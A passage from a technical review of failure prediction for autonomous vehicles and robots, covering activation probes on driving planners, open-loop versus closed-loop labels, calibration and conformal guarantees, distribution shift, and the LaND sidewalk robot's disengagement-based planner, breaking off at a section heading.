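Advani and colleagues also tried a method that needs no failure labels and raises the score when activations are unlike those produced by the training data. It reached 0.729 for LaneSegNet but only chance level, about 0.5, for VAD.

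### Do the activations add anything?

A probe with a lower AUROC could still detect failures that the other predictor misses. Advani and colleagues therefore added the activations to the observable signals, retrained the predictor and tested it on the same frames. For LaneSegNet, AUROC changed by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Combining the scores of two separately trained predictors raised it by 0.007 (−0.002 to 0.015). For VAD, the activations gave no gain distinguishable from chance on any label for which they report a combined score.

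The activations may still contain further information. VAD computes its planned points from them, so an ideal predictor with both inputs would do at least as well as one with the observable signals alone. But a small probe has to learn which part of the 512 numbers is useful and what VAD's last layers do with them. *ActProbe* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with robots, whose internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the behaviour of the policy. Advani and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate predictors might extract more information from the activations.

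The ADE label also favours the observable signals, because the planned points are part of its definition. *LaWanle* (2026) points out that a planner can get low displacement errors on nuScenes, the collection of recorded drives used for VAD, by simply continuing the car's current motion. A predictor that gets both the current motion and the plan can check whether the plan continues that motion, which may be why the two work so much better together than separately.

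Advani and colleagues address this problem with the last two labels in the table, which depend on road users and road boundaries that the 24 numbers don't describe. The activations still had no clear advantage. The heading label was misleading in another way, because heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. The navigation command alone therefore reached an AUROC of 0.795, but within sharp curves every predictor was close to chance. A predictor can score well by recognising the kind of situation, as with low speed in the BMW recordings.

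The result for nearby road users is less convincing, because another study predicted a similar label much more accurately from VAD's activations. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses VAD's activations for the plan and for up to 100 road users. Its label is positive when the plan comes within a metre of a road user's recorded path. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.851, while a comparable probe in the audit, with 32 road users, reached 0.697. The two labels differ in detail and are positive for different shares of frames, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the audit's probes missed relevant information in the activations.

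Xiong and colleagues then added VAD's predictions of where the other road users would go, relative to the plan. This raised AUROC to 0.907. A fixed rule that only checks these predictions for overlap with the plan reached 0.716. So these outputs help a monitor that already has the activations, but it is still unclear whether the activations would help a monitor that already has the outputs. Xiong and colleagues didn't train a monitor on the outputs alone, and the audit's 24 numbers leave out the predicted paths of other road users. Outside driving, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that activations detected the failures of AI agents better than the text and structure of their transcripts did.

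### What driving policies represent before a crash

Activations are most likely to give early warning of a crash if the policy represents the danger early. Jeon, Kim and colleagues examined this in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (June 2026). They divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and trained linear probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations, so it finds information that the network already holds in a simple form. They did not train a failure predictor.

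In simulated crashes of a policy trained to imitate human drivers, the probe's signal for the area around the car was weak and diffuse four, three and two seconds before the crash, and became clear only in the last second. A second policy, trained by trial and error in simulation, showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely for a detailed analysis.

Jeon and colleagues consider this too late to avoid the crash, but that depends on the speed. With braking at 8 m/s², a car that is one second away from a stationary obstacle can still stop if it is going slower than 58 km/h. An oncoming vehicle leaves less room, and the signal may appear well under a second before the crash. The choice of cases also affects the result, because a policy that predicts a dangerous movement early will often avoid the crash, leaving mostly late predictions in a sample of crashes.

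The researchers also changed the activations for one other vehicle to shift its predicted position, then used another probe to check whether the car's own plan changed. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating policy and 37 of 58 for the other policy. This suggests that predictions about other vehicles influence the plan, although the researchers measured the change in the decoded plan and not in a new simulated drive.

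The audit and the probing study are compatible. If a policy doesn't represent a danger until the last second, its activations will add little to an early warning. And if its predictions shape the plan, the plan already contains some of the same information. Both possibilities would help explain the audit's result. But neither study confirms the other, because Advani and colleagues studied the errors of camera-based networks on recorded drives, while Jeon and colleagues studied simulated crashes of policies that receive the positions of other vehicles directly.

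A monitor that uses a planner's activations can also warn of a collision with an object the planner hasn't detected. Xiong and colleagues tested four planners and found that 11% to 21% of the predicted collisions involved such an object. Their monitor still usually ranked these cases above harmless ones, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.89. It may have recognised situations in which the planner often fails, without detecting any sign of the object itself. But at a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others.

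### Safe plans with large errors, and crashes with small ones

Hecker and colleagues and the audit both use open-loop labels, which come from comparing a decision with a recording without carrying it out. In a closed-loop test, the car executes the plan, and its actions change what it observes next. An open-loop error may therefore not lead to a failure in closed loop, and a closed-loop failure can occur without an open-loop error.

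If a car plans to drive straight ahead v metres per second faster than the human did, its planned points are off by 0.5v, 1v and so on up to 3v metres, or 1.75v on average. The ADE therefore exceeds two metres once v is above 1.14 metres per second, or about 4 km/h, and the plan is labelled 1 even on an empty road where the extra speed is harmless. Such cases are probably common. Three seconds ahead, 79% of VAD's plans were more than a metre too far forward or back, while 32% were more than a metre off to the side. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this penalty for valid alternatives among the reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree.

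Drives that end in a crash can also have small planning errors. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) ran the VaVAM planner in simulated scenes reconstructed from nuScenes. The median distance between the plans and the human path was 1.2 metres in drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in completed drives. A two-metre threshold would thus mark about half of the plans from completed drives as failures, but fewer than half of those from collision drives. Even a perfect predictor of this label would tend to give the completed drives the higher risk. The distances may be smaller in collision drives partly because a crash ends the drive before the car has strayed far from the human path.

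Zhang and colleagues then smoothed the middle of each plan and kept its endpoint fixed. This changed the average error by only three centimetres, but VaVAM's closed-loop driving score, which combines progress with safety and comfort, rose from 23.1 to 39.6. For another planner, UniAD, the score rose from 27.8 to 37.3 even though the error increased slightly. The original plans often included abrupt movements that the car couldn't follow well, and these movements have little effect on displacement error.

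A comparison between planners gives a similar result. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven planners and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop driving score (p = 0.43). The planners VAD and Hydra-NeXt had displacement errors of 0.91 and 0.92 metres but driving scores of 39 and 66. Seven planners are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship, and the comparison doesn't show how well displacement error identifies when a particular planner drives badly.

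Open-loop labels are easy to produce and reproducible, and they let researchers compare predictors on identical frames, as the audit does. Engineers can also use them to find moments when a planner departs from human driving, then review those moments or collect more training data for them. But *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop tests can't measure how errors accumulate, how other road users react or whether the car recovers. For example, Hecker and colleagues' driving model always received the human's recent speed and steering, so its own mistakes never built up.

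A predictor trained on displacement error therefore doesn't estimate the probability of a crash, and a car shouldn't use it to choose plans. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and most recorded drivers in such situations kept going. A plan that slows down as a precaution would get a high predicted error, so a car that chose the plan with the lowest predicted error would drive on.

Labels based on distance to other road users relate more directly to safety, even when they come from a recording. Xiong and colleagues also tested their approach in closed loop, with monitors retrained on simulated drives. UniAD drove through dangerous simulated scenarios and braked to a standstill whenever the monitor raised an alarm. Its collision rate fell from 63.9% to 26.5% when the monitor used only activations, and to 23.7% when it also used the predicted paths. The fixed overlap rule reduced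 it to 33.3%. Since every scenario was dangerous, the test couldn't measure the drawbacks of unnecessary braking. On the ordinary drives in nuScenes, the better monitor missed about half of the episodes in which a plan came too close to another road user, even with a false alarm allowed every two minutes.

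## Calibrated failure probabilities for camera-controlled vehicles

A rule such as "brake when the risk of failure exceeds 5%" needs accurate probabilities, which a high AUROC doesn't guarantee. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) estimates these probabilities from camera images and gives each one a margin of error.

In the test systems, a neural network turns camera images directly into actions. The predictor has no map or model of the vehicle's physics. It uses the most recent images and actions to estimate the probability that the vehicle will be safe k steps later, and the failure probability is one minus this number. Only the state at step k counts, so a car that leaves the track at step 40 and is back on it at step 60 is safe for a horizon of 60. The estimated failure probability can therefore be lower than the probability of failing at any time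 up to the horizon.

| Test system | Unsafe when | Horizons (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car | the car is off the track | 60, 120, 180 |
| Simulated cart balancing a pole | the pole leans by more than 6° | 10, 20, 30 |
| Donkey Car, a small physical car with a camera | the car leaves the right-hand lane | 30, 60, 90 |

Mao and colleagues chose these systems over recordings from public roads because such recordings contain too few safety violations.

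### Predicting directly or through a forecast

The simplest design, which Mao and colleagues call monolithic, is a single network that predicts safety directly from past images. A composite predictor first forecasts what the camera will show and then predicts safety from the forecast. Forecasting whole images takes a lot of computation, so most of their composite predictors use an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code, for example 32 numbers. A forecaster (an LSTM or a transformer) predicts the codes some steps ahead, and an evaluator classifies them as safe or unsafe. The encoder and forecaster together form a world model, a learned substitute for the real environment.

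A composite predictor has to learn how scenes change over time, while a monolithic one learns only from the safety labels. But its forecasting errors accumulate, and its evaluator may receive codes or images unlike any in its training data.

Mao and colleagues conclude that composite predictors do better at long horizons, but the advantage is not consistent. They compare F1 scores, which combine the share of "safe" predictions that are correct with the share of safe situations the predictor identifies. On the racing car, the best composite predictor scored 94.6% at 60 steps and 79.0% at 180, compared with 88.0% and 75.1% for the best monolithic ones. Another composite predictor scored 61.5% at 180 steps, the lowest of all the predictors. On each of the other two systems, the best composite and monolithic predictors tied at the longest horizon.

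All the predictors missed many failures at long horizons. For the racing car at a horizon of 180 steps, they classified between 34% and 54% of the unsafe situations as safe. Mao and colleagues report these errors as the "false positive rate" because they count "safe" as the positive result. They argue that for such uncertain systems, predicting a probability is better than giving a yes-or-no answer.

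### Measuring calibration error

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. To check this, engineers group situations with similar predictions and compare the average prediction in each group with the observed frequency. Here is an invented example with 1,000 situations:

| Predicted failure probability | Situations | Failures | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
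| 5% | 600 | 18 | 3% | 2 points |
| 20% | 300 | 75 | 25% | 5 points |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of situations in each group:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.047.

A low ECE doesn't make a predictor useful. In the example, 133 of the 1,000 situations end in failure, so a predictor that always predicts a 13.3% chance of failure would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing risky situations from safe ones.

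Mao and colleagues trained their predictors on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, which distorts the predicted probabilities (see the earlier formula for weighted training). They then corrected the outputs with separate calibration data. For the racing car, the best method was isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from scores to observed frequencies. If 93% of the calibration examples with scores around 0.8 were safe, the corrected output for those scores is 0.93.

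The correction lowered the ECE in 71 of 72 comparisons. These are the results at the longest horizons for a monolithic image network and for the composite predictor with the best racing-car scores:

| System | Monolithic, before and after | Composite, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 180 steps | 0.139 → 0.009 | 0.052 → 0.0002 |
| Cart and pole, 30 steps | 0.739 → 0.006 | 0.259 → 0.011 |
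| Donkey Car, 90 steps | 0.280 → 0.075 | 0.221 → 0.146 |

The physical car was the hardest to calibrate. Some of the uncalibrated figures are doubtful because they conflict with the Brier scores that Mao and colleagues report. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). It cannot be smaller than the square of the ECE on the same data, because the average of squared errors is at least the square of the average error. For the monolithic network on the cart and pole, an ECE of 0.739 implies a Brier score of at least 0.546, but the reported score is 0.190. Several other pairs conflict in the same way, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

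### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out data to set a margin for its next prediction. The standard procedure is easiest to follow with a model that forecasts where a pedestrian will walk:

1. Engineers set aside N recorded walks that played no part in training. For each one, they measure the largest distance between the forecast and the actual path.
2. They choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the N errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 walks and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error, say 0.8 metres.
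3. They draw a region with a radius of 0.8 metres around each new forecast.

If the next pedestrian's walk comes from the same source as the 99 others, the pedestrian stays inside the region with a probability of at least 90%. The new walk's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of them it is no larger than the chosen error. This holds even if the forecasts are poor, since a poor model gets a large radius. But a low miss rate takes a lot of data, at least 999 held-out walks for α = 0.001.

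The error of a predicted failure probability can't be measured in a single case, because the outcome is either 0 or 1. Mao and colleagues therefore sort held-out examples by predicted probability and divide them into bins of equal size. From each bin they repeatedly draw a random sample, with replacement, and calculate the gap between its average prediction and the share of its examples that were safe. They sort these gaps and take the one at the conformal position for α = 0.05 as the bin's margin c. A new prediction g that falls into the bin becomes the interval from g − c to g + c.

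Mao and colleagues tested the margins on new data from the same systems, using monolithic predictors with a horizon of 18 steps. The margins covered 96.2% of the gaps for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart and pole, and 98.5% for the Donkey Car, against a target of 95%. On average, they extended 9.2, 4.1 and 6.3 percentage points on each side, respectively.

Margins of this size are too wide for small risks. For a racing car with a predicted failure probability of 5%, the average margin gives an interval from 0 to about 14%, which is of little use to a rule that brakes at 5%.

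The guarantee also applies only to the average within a bin, not to single situations. Suppose half the situations in a bin carry no risk, the other half carry a 20% risk, and the predictor gives 10% for all of them. The average is then exactly right even though every individual prediction is wrong. Mao and colleagues set out to bound the error for the particular images the car has seen, but their theorem covers only one more random sample from the same recorded bin. Drawing more such samples adds no information about new drives, for which the evidence is the coverage on test data.

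### Earlier bounds on missed failures and false alarms

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) bounded how often a failure predictor is wrong. Their method works with any fixed policy, even if its inner workings are unknown. They treat each complete run as one example. An alarm at any time before a failure counts as a correct prediction, and an alarm at any time in a successful run counts as a false positive. Whole runs are independent of one another, as the bound requires, whereas neighbouring images are not.

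The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. The engineers fix one distribution in advance, adjust it using N training runs, and draw a network from the result. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the expected error satisfies

error ≤ training error + √[ (KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N) ],

where KL measures how far training has moved the distribution from its starting point.

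Farid, Snyder and colleagues tested this on a drone that avoids obstacles using depth images. It needs half a second to stop, so an alarm must come at least ten images before the crash. With obstacles placed at random, the drone crashed in 25.3% of simulated flights. The measured rate of wrong predictions was 10.1%, below the bound of 12.8%. In 15 flights with the real drone, the predictor made one mistake, a false alarm. In another 15 with obstacles hidden behind others, it predicted all nine crashes and raised two false alarms. For a robot arm picking up mugs, the real error rate slightly exceeded the bound of 13.0% in one of three settings, with four errors in 30 trials. With so few trials, this could easily be chance.

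A bound on the total error isn't enough when failures are rare. In one of their examples, the risk of failure never exceeds 50% in any situation the predictor can distinguish, and 12.5% of cases fail overall. The predictor with the fewest errors never raises an alarm, so it misses every failure. They therefore derived separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms, which let engineers give missed failures more weight.

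Road vehicles fail far less often than this drone. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root in the formula is at least 0.022. If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs, a predictor that never raises an alarm is wrong in only 0.1% of runs, so a bound of at least 2.2% is useless. The separate bound for missed failures depends on how many failures the data contain, and collecting 1,000 failures would take about a million runs. Farid, Snyder and colleagues say that their method, like other statistical methods, has difficulty giving meaningful guarantees when the success rate is, for example, 99.9%.

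They preferred PAC-Bayes to conformal prediction because the ordinary conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected, so a predictor calibrated on one unlucky set can miss the target. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) later used a stricter conformal rule that addresses this in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. It lowers the miss rate used for calibration from α to α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N). With 1,000 held-out runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the stricter rule takes the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st. The 90% coverage then holds for at least 95% of calibration sets.

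*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes another early monitor, which checks forecasts of other road users' movements and detects only the errors that affect the autonomous vehicle. For example, a forecast that another car will stay in its lane is equally wrong whichever way that car turns, but the error matters only if it turns into the vehicle's path.

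To tell them apart, the monitor uses the planner's cost function, a score that rises with, for example, closeness to other vehicles. The forecasting network generates possible futures, each with a predicted cost, and the monitor raises an alarm if the actual cost is higher than nearly all of these predictions. Farid, Veer and colleagues define an anomaly as an actual cost in the top 5% of the predicted distribution. If the monitor draws 60 futures and raises an alarm only when the actual cost is at least as high as all 60, the false-positive rate is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Engineers can calculate this bound without any driving data. However, the bounds on false positives and missed anomalies always add up to 100%, so in this example the bound on missed anomalies is 95.4%, which is too high to be useful.

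The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.946 on 2,568 short driving sequences in which a person had marked the harmful forecast errors by eye, compared with 0.693 for a monitor that reacts to any unlikely movement. A version designed to miss at most 5% of anomalies missed 13.9% of the errors the person had marked. The mathematics was sound, but such a guarantee holds only for failure as the formula defines it. Here the formula counted the top 5% of costs as anomalies, and the person's idea of a harmful error was broader. The best setting in hindsight corresponded to roughly the top 35%.

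This monitor reacts once events start to differ from the forecast. Later methods build a margin for forecast errors into the plan, so the car keeps its distance in advance.

### When new situations differ from the calibration data

Conformal guarantees require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Calibrating in light traffic and then driving at rush hour violates this condition. The PAC-Bayes bound similarly requires new runs to come from the same distribution as the training runs.

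Mao and colleagues address distortions in forecast images, which are one kind of change. For each image, their method gives the evaluator several altered copies, such as rotated ones, and adjusts the network slightly to make its average answer more decisive. This requires no labels. On 500 strongly distorted racing-car images, the share of unsafe images judged safe fell from 52.8% to 7.1%. On the Donkey Car, it fell from 18.3% to 9.2%. However, this adjustment can also make the network overconfident, so its probabilities would need to be recalibrated.

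For unfamiliar driving situations, Mao and colleagues rely on the conformal intervals, which they expect to widen when the predictor is uncertain. But each bin's margin is fixed before deployment, so an unfamiliar situation gets a wider interval only if its prediction happens to fall into a bin with a larger margin. A confidently wrong prediction may well fall into a bin with a small margin.

Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, recalibrate during operation. They assume that the change depends on something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model learns how road users move at different densities. When the vehicle observes a new density, the model generates movements to match, and the planner calculates its margins from these. The paper reports safe behaviour in a simulator under several kinds of change. The method can't correct for errors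 in the generated movements, or for a change that the observed quantity doesn't reflect, such as drivers becoming more aggressive at the same traffic density.

### When the car acts on its predictions

A car changes the data once it acts on a predictor, even if the outside world stays the same. Suppose a passive monitor correctly assigns a 20% failure probability to each of 100 situations. Once the car brakes in all of them, perhaps two end in a crash. The 20% was right for the old policy, but the observed frequency is now 2%. If engineers retrain the predictor on the new drives without including the braking as an input, it will rate these situations as safe. The car will then stop braking, and the crashes will return. Using the predictor to choose among plans adds a further bias, because the plan with the lowest predicted risk is often one whose risk the predictor underestimates.

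The drone's guarantee still holds because the drone flies exactly as it did in training until the first alarm, and then stops. The guarantee bounds missed crashes but doesn't cover the safety of the stop itself. A car's response is more complicated because braking on a busy road affects the drivers behind it, and the car then has to keep driving.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured this effect with simulated vehicles crossing each other's paths. They recorded encounters in which the vehicles kept no margin for forecast errors, calculated conformal margins from these encounters, and had the vehicles plan with them. Because the vehicles react to each other, this changed how they moved. To correct for this, Binny and Dixit repeatedly collect new encounters with the current margins, recalculate the margins, and move most of the way to the new values, until the margins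 settle. In one version, they also retrain the forecasting model each time.

| Method | Two vehicles: forecast misses (target 15%) | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: forecast misses (target 10%) | Three vehicles: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

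A forecast is a miss if the other vehicle ended up outside the forecast region, and success means reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision. With two vehicles, only one of which used margins, a single calibration made the margins far too large, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three vehicles, all using margins, a single calibration made the margins much too small. A guarantee based on passive data can therefore fail because the margins are too large or too small.

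In simplified terms, repeated calibration settles on a stable margin if widening the margin by one metre changes the margin that the resulting behaviour requires by less than one metre. Binny and Dixit prove this assuming that behaviour changes smoothly with the margin. In practice, repeated calibration without retraining was unstable with three vehicles, and the margins started to change again when they ran it for longer.

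The guarantee also holds only once the margins have settled, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out. Their own method is meant to keep every round safe. It starts with a margin large enough for any behaviour. After each round, it calculates the conformal radius from new runs and adds the most that the planned change in the car's driving could alter the others' movements. The required radius depends on the new plan and the plan depends on the radius, so they derive a formula that resolves both at once. If the current radius is r and the new data require only q, the next radius is

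(q + κr) / (1 + κ),

where κ is an upper limit on how strongly a change in the radius feeds back into the others' movements. In a test with simulated quadcopters, r was 8 metres, q was 1.31 and κ was 0.6, which gives 3.82 metres for the next round. After five rounds, the radius was about one metre.

In their simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian, the forecasts did not account for the pedestrian's reaction to the car. A region with a radius of about 0.54 metres, based on runs without this interaction, almost never contained the pedestrian, although the target was 90%. The robust method's radius settled at 0.78 metres and met the target in every round. A pedestrian who leaves the region isn't necessarily hit, since this pedestrian moves away from the car. In the quadcopter tests, even the simpler methods had no collisions, probably because the other aircraft had learned to fly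 among cautious neighbours and barely reacted to the change.

This guarantee depends on knowing how strongly people react to the car. Engineers can estimate this from data, but if they underestimate it, the margin will be too small. The proof that the radius settles also requires κ to be below one third, so it doesn't cover the quadcopter result, where κ = 0.6. In the pedestrian test, the car fixes all its actions before the encounter begins and repeats the encounter 1,000 times in each round. A car on a public road has to respond while the pedestrian is moving, and it rarely meets the same situation twice.

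## Choosing actions with a predictor trained on human interventions

A predictor that receives only past images and actions gives one failure probability for each situation. To choose its next move, a vehicle needs a separate probability for each move it could make. In *LaND* ("Learning to Navigate from Disengagements"), Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) at the University of California, Berkeley, built a predictor that gives these separate probabilities for a small wheeled robot that drives on sidewalks.

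A person follows the robot with a remote control. The person switches off automated driving when the robot hits an obstacle, drives into the street or turns into a driveway, or is about to do so, then steers it back onto the sidewalk and switches automated driving on again. These disengagements are the only failure labels, so the labels depend partly on how cautious the person is, as they do on the road. The robot has no map and no description of its task. It stays on the sidewalk only because leaving it leads to a disengagement.

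Every half metre, the robot recorded a camera image, its steering command and whether a person had disengaged it. Kahn and colleagues collected 34,800 of these records over six hours and 17.4 kilometres, with 1,926 disengagements, or one every nine metres. Six months of BMW's test drives contained only about a third more disengagements.

### Predicting the outcome of planned actions

The network takes the current image o and the next H steering commands, and outputs a disengagement probability for each step:

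f(o, a₁, …, a_H) = (d₁, …, d_H).

A convolutional network, which detects visual patterns, first turns the image into a list of numbers. These numbers become the starting hidden state of an LSTM, which processes the planned commands one at a time and outputs a probability after each. This LSTM runs through the planned future, unlike the one in the BMW predictors, which runs through the past. The network's only input about the past is one image, so it can't estimate how fast a pedestrian is walking.

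The network can learn the effects of different actions only if the robot has tried them. Kahn and colleagues had several policies drive the robot, including LaND itself and the two methods they compared it with. *BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), an earlier project with the same type of robot, used random commands that changed gradually, because with purely random ones the robot would mostly have driven straight ahead.

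BADGR's network has the same structure but predicts collisions, bumpy ground and the robot's position. Its labels come from the robot's own sensors, whereas LaND's come from the person with the remote control. In urban areas, a laser scanner registered a collision as soon as an obstacle was close, so that the robot wouldn't damage property. Off-road, where the scanner mistook grass for obstacles, the motion sensors registered a collision only when an obstacle stopped the robot.

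BADGR also keeps predictions separate from goals, so the engineers could use the same network and change only the planner's objective. In an urban test, the robot reached its destination in all 25 runs, whether or not the planner penalised bumpy ground. With the penalty, average bumpiness fell from 15.0 to 8.7.

### Padding sequences after a disengagement

Suppose the planning horizon is eight steps and the person disengages the robot at step three. Only three steps of the recording are usable, because the following commands come from the person repositioning the robot. If Kahn and colleagues had used only complete sequences, the training data would have contained no disengagements closer than eight steps away. They therefore fill the remaining steps with commands drawn at random from the data and label those steps "disengaged".

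The labels in this example are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, so dₕ is the probability that a disengagement has happened by step h, not the hazard at step h.

The network could also learn to associate jerky steering with disengagement, because the random commands are drawn independently and jump from left to right, while a real drive is smoother. This would probably do little harm in a planner that mostly considers smooth paths, but it could make the network overestimate the risk of a sudden swerve.

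### Sampling, scoring and replanning

The planner looks for the action sequence with the lowest cost:

C = Σₕ [ dₕ + α (aₕ − g)² ].

The heading g is the direction the robot should take at a junction (left, right or straight on), and α sets how much following it matters compared with avoiding disengagements. The test routes had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set α to zero, which reduced the cost to the sum of the predicted probabilities.

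Because of the padding, this sum is the expected number of steps, out of the next H, that the robot will lose to a disengagement. If H is eight, a disengagement that is certain to occur at step three gives a sum of 6, and one at step eight gives a sum of 1. The planner therefore chooses the commands expected to take the robot furthest within the horizon. It controls only the steering. If it also controlled the speed, it could reduce the sum by stopping.

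The planner can't try every possible sequence, so it uses a sampling method from *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019). At each step:

1. The planner takes its previous plan, moves it forward by one step and generates 8,192 random variations of it.
2. The network predicts the disengagement probabilities for each variation, and the planner adds them up to get its cost.
3. The planner averages all the variations, giving each one a weight of exp(−50C).
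4. The robot executes the first command of this average, takes a new image and starts again.

In each variation, the command for step h is

ãₕ = β (âₕ₊₁ + ε) + (1 − β) ãₕ₋₁,

where â is the previous plan, ε is random noise and β is 0.5. Half of each command thus comes from the one before it, which makes the path smoother. Without this link, a random left turn would often be followed by a random right turn, and few variations would go far enough to one side to get around a parked bicycle.

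The weights in the third step strongly favour the best sequences. A sequence whose cost is 0.02 higher than the best one's gets 37% of its weight, and one whose cost is 0.1 higher gets 0.7%. Averaging can still fail when two ways around an obstacle are equally good, because the average of a left turn and a right turn leads straight into it. Starting from the previous plan makes this less likely, since most variations pass the obstacle on the same side as that plan.

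Replanning at every step also limits the effect of prediction errors. If the network is wrong about step eight, the robot can still revise its plan using the seven new images it sees before then.

### What balanced training does to the probabilities

Neural networks are trained on minibatches, small groups of examples that each produce one adjustment of the weights. Kahn and colleagues fill half of each minibatch with sequences that end in a disengagement and half with sequences that contain none, because the network would otherwise train on too few disengagements.

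As with the balanced BMW clips, this raises the predicted probabilities. Let π be the share of sequences in the original data that contain a disengagement. Balancing gives each of them

w = (1 − π) / π

times the weight of a harmless one. The effect is easiest to see in the odds, p / (1 − p). For the probability of a disengagement anywhere in the sequence, balancing multiplies the true odds by w, so the correction divides the output's odds by w:

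p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] × [π / (1 − π)].

For example, if 5% of the original sequences contain a disengagement, w is 19 and an output of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of 32%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a general version of this rule for any change in the base rate, the share of positive cases. In an example from *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011), the ratio of rare to common cases is 1:2 in training and 1:6 in reality, so w is 3.

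The correct π is the share of failures in the collected data, even if the robot later fails much less often, because the robot improves by choosing different actions and the network already receives the actions as input. This input also lets the network learn that a situation is safe with one command and dangerous with another, which a passive monitor can't learn.

Elkan's proof assumes that only the number of failures changes and that the failures look the same as before. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested a method that violates this assumption by interpolating between real examples of the rare class to create new ones, and found that the formula no longer restored the right probabilities. Padding probably has a similar effect in LaND, because only sequences with a disengagement receive random commands.

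The formula also leaves the network's own errors uncorrected, as Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) point out in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*. They recommend fitting a flexible curve on data with the original proportions, with the log-odds of the network's output as the input. The popular alternative, Platt's scaling, fits a logistic regression to the raw output, and they prove that this can't recover the true probabilities even if the network has learned the balanced data perfectly.

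### When balancing changes the robot's choice

As with weighted training, the order of two plans survives if the planner compares only their probabilities of disengagement by the last step. Phelps and colleagues show that the correction shifts every plan's log odds by the same amount:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = ln[q / (1 − q)] + ln π₀,

where π₀ is the share of harmless examples that remain after balancing. In Liu's experiments on five data sets unrelated to driving, discarding common cases until both classes were equal raised the average calibration error from 0.052 to 0.186. The AUROC, which depends only on the order, fell from 0.850 to 0.839. Part of this damage came from having less data to train on.

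LaND's planner, however, compares sums over all the steps. Let Fₕ be the true probability of a disengagement by step h, and F the probability by the end of the sequence. Since balancing applies to whole sequences, the network's output for step h is approximately

dₕ = w Fₕ / (1 + (w − 1) F).

The denominator grows with F, so balancing inflates the outputs for a safe plan more than those for a dangerous one, which can reverse the order of the sums. In an invented example, w is 19 and the horizon is four steps. Plan A passes close to a rubbish bin at step one, with a clear sidewalk behind it. Plan B leads towards a driveway, which the robot reaches at step four.

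| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of disengagement by steps 1 to 4 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0, 0.50 |
| True sum | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Network output | 0.68, 0.68, 0.68, 0.68 | 0, 0, 0, 0.95 |
| Sum of outputs | 2.71 | 0.95 |

Plan A has the better true sum, but the planner chooses plan B, which is five times as likely to end in a disengagement. The outputs for step four alone are still in the right order.

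Engineers could correct this by applying the odds formula to the last step and then reducing the earlier outputs in the same proportion. Applying the formula to each step separately would give the wrong probabilities. If the true probability is 10% by the first step and 50% by the last, the first output is 0.19, which the formula would turn into 1.2% instead of 10%.

How much this matters for LaND depends on the horizon, which Kahn and colleagues don't report. With a horizon of four steps, at most 4 × 1,926 / 34,800 = 22% of their sequences contain a disengagement, so w is at least 3.5. With w = 3.5, the sums in the example are 1.12 and 0.78, still in the wrong order. With eight steps, up to 44% of the sequences contain a disengagement and w could be as low as 1.3, which would have little effect.

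Replanning makes the error less serious, because the robot has three more chances to turn away before it reaches the driveway. But when the robot also needs to follow directions, α is above zero and the planner weighs the disengagement probabilities against the desired heading. Balancing inflates those probabilities, so it would make the robot less likely to take a slightly risky turn.

### How far the robot drove

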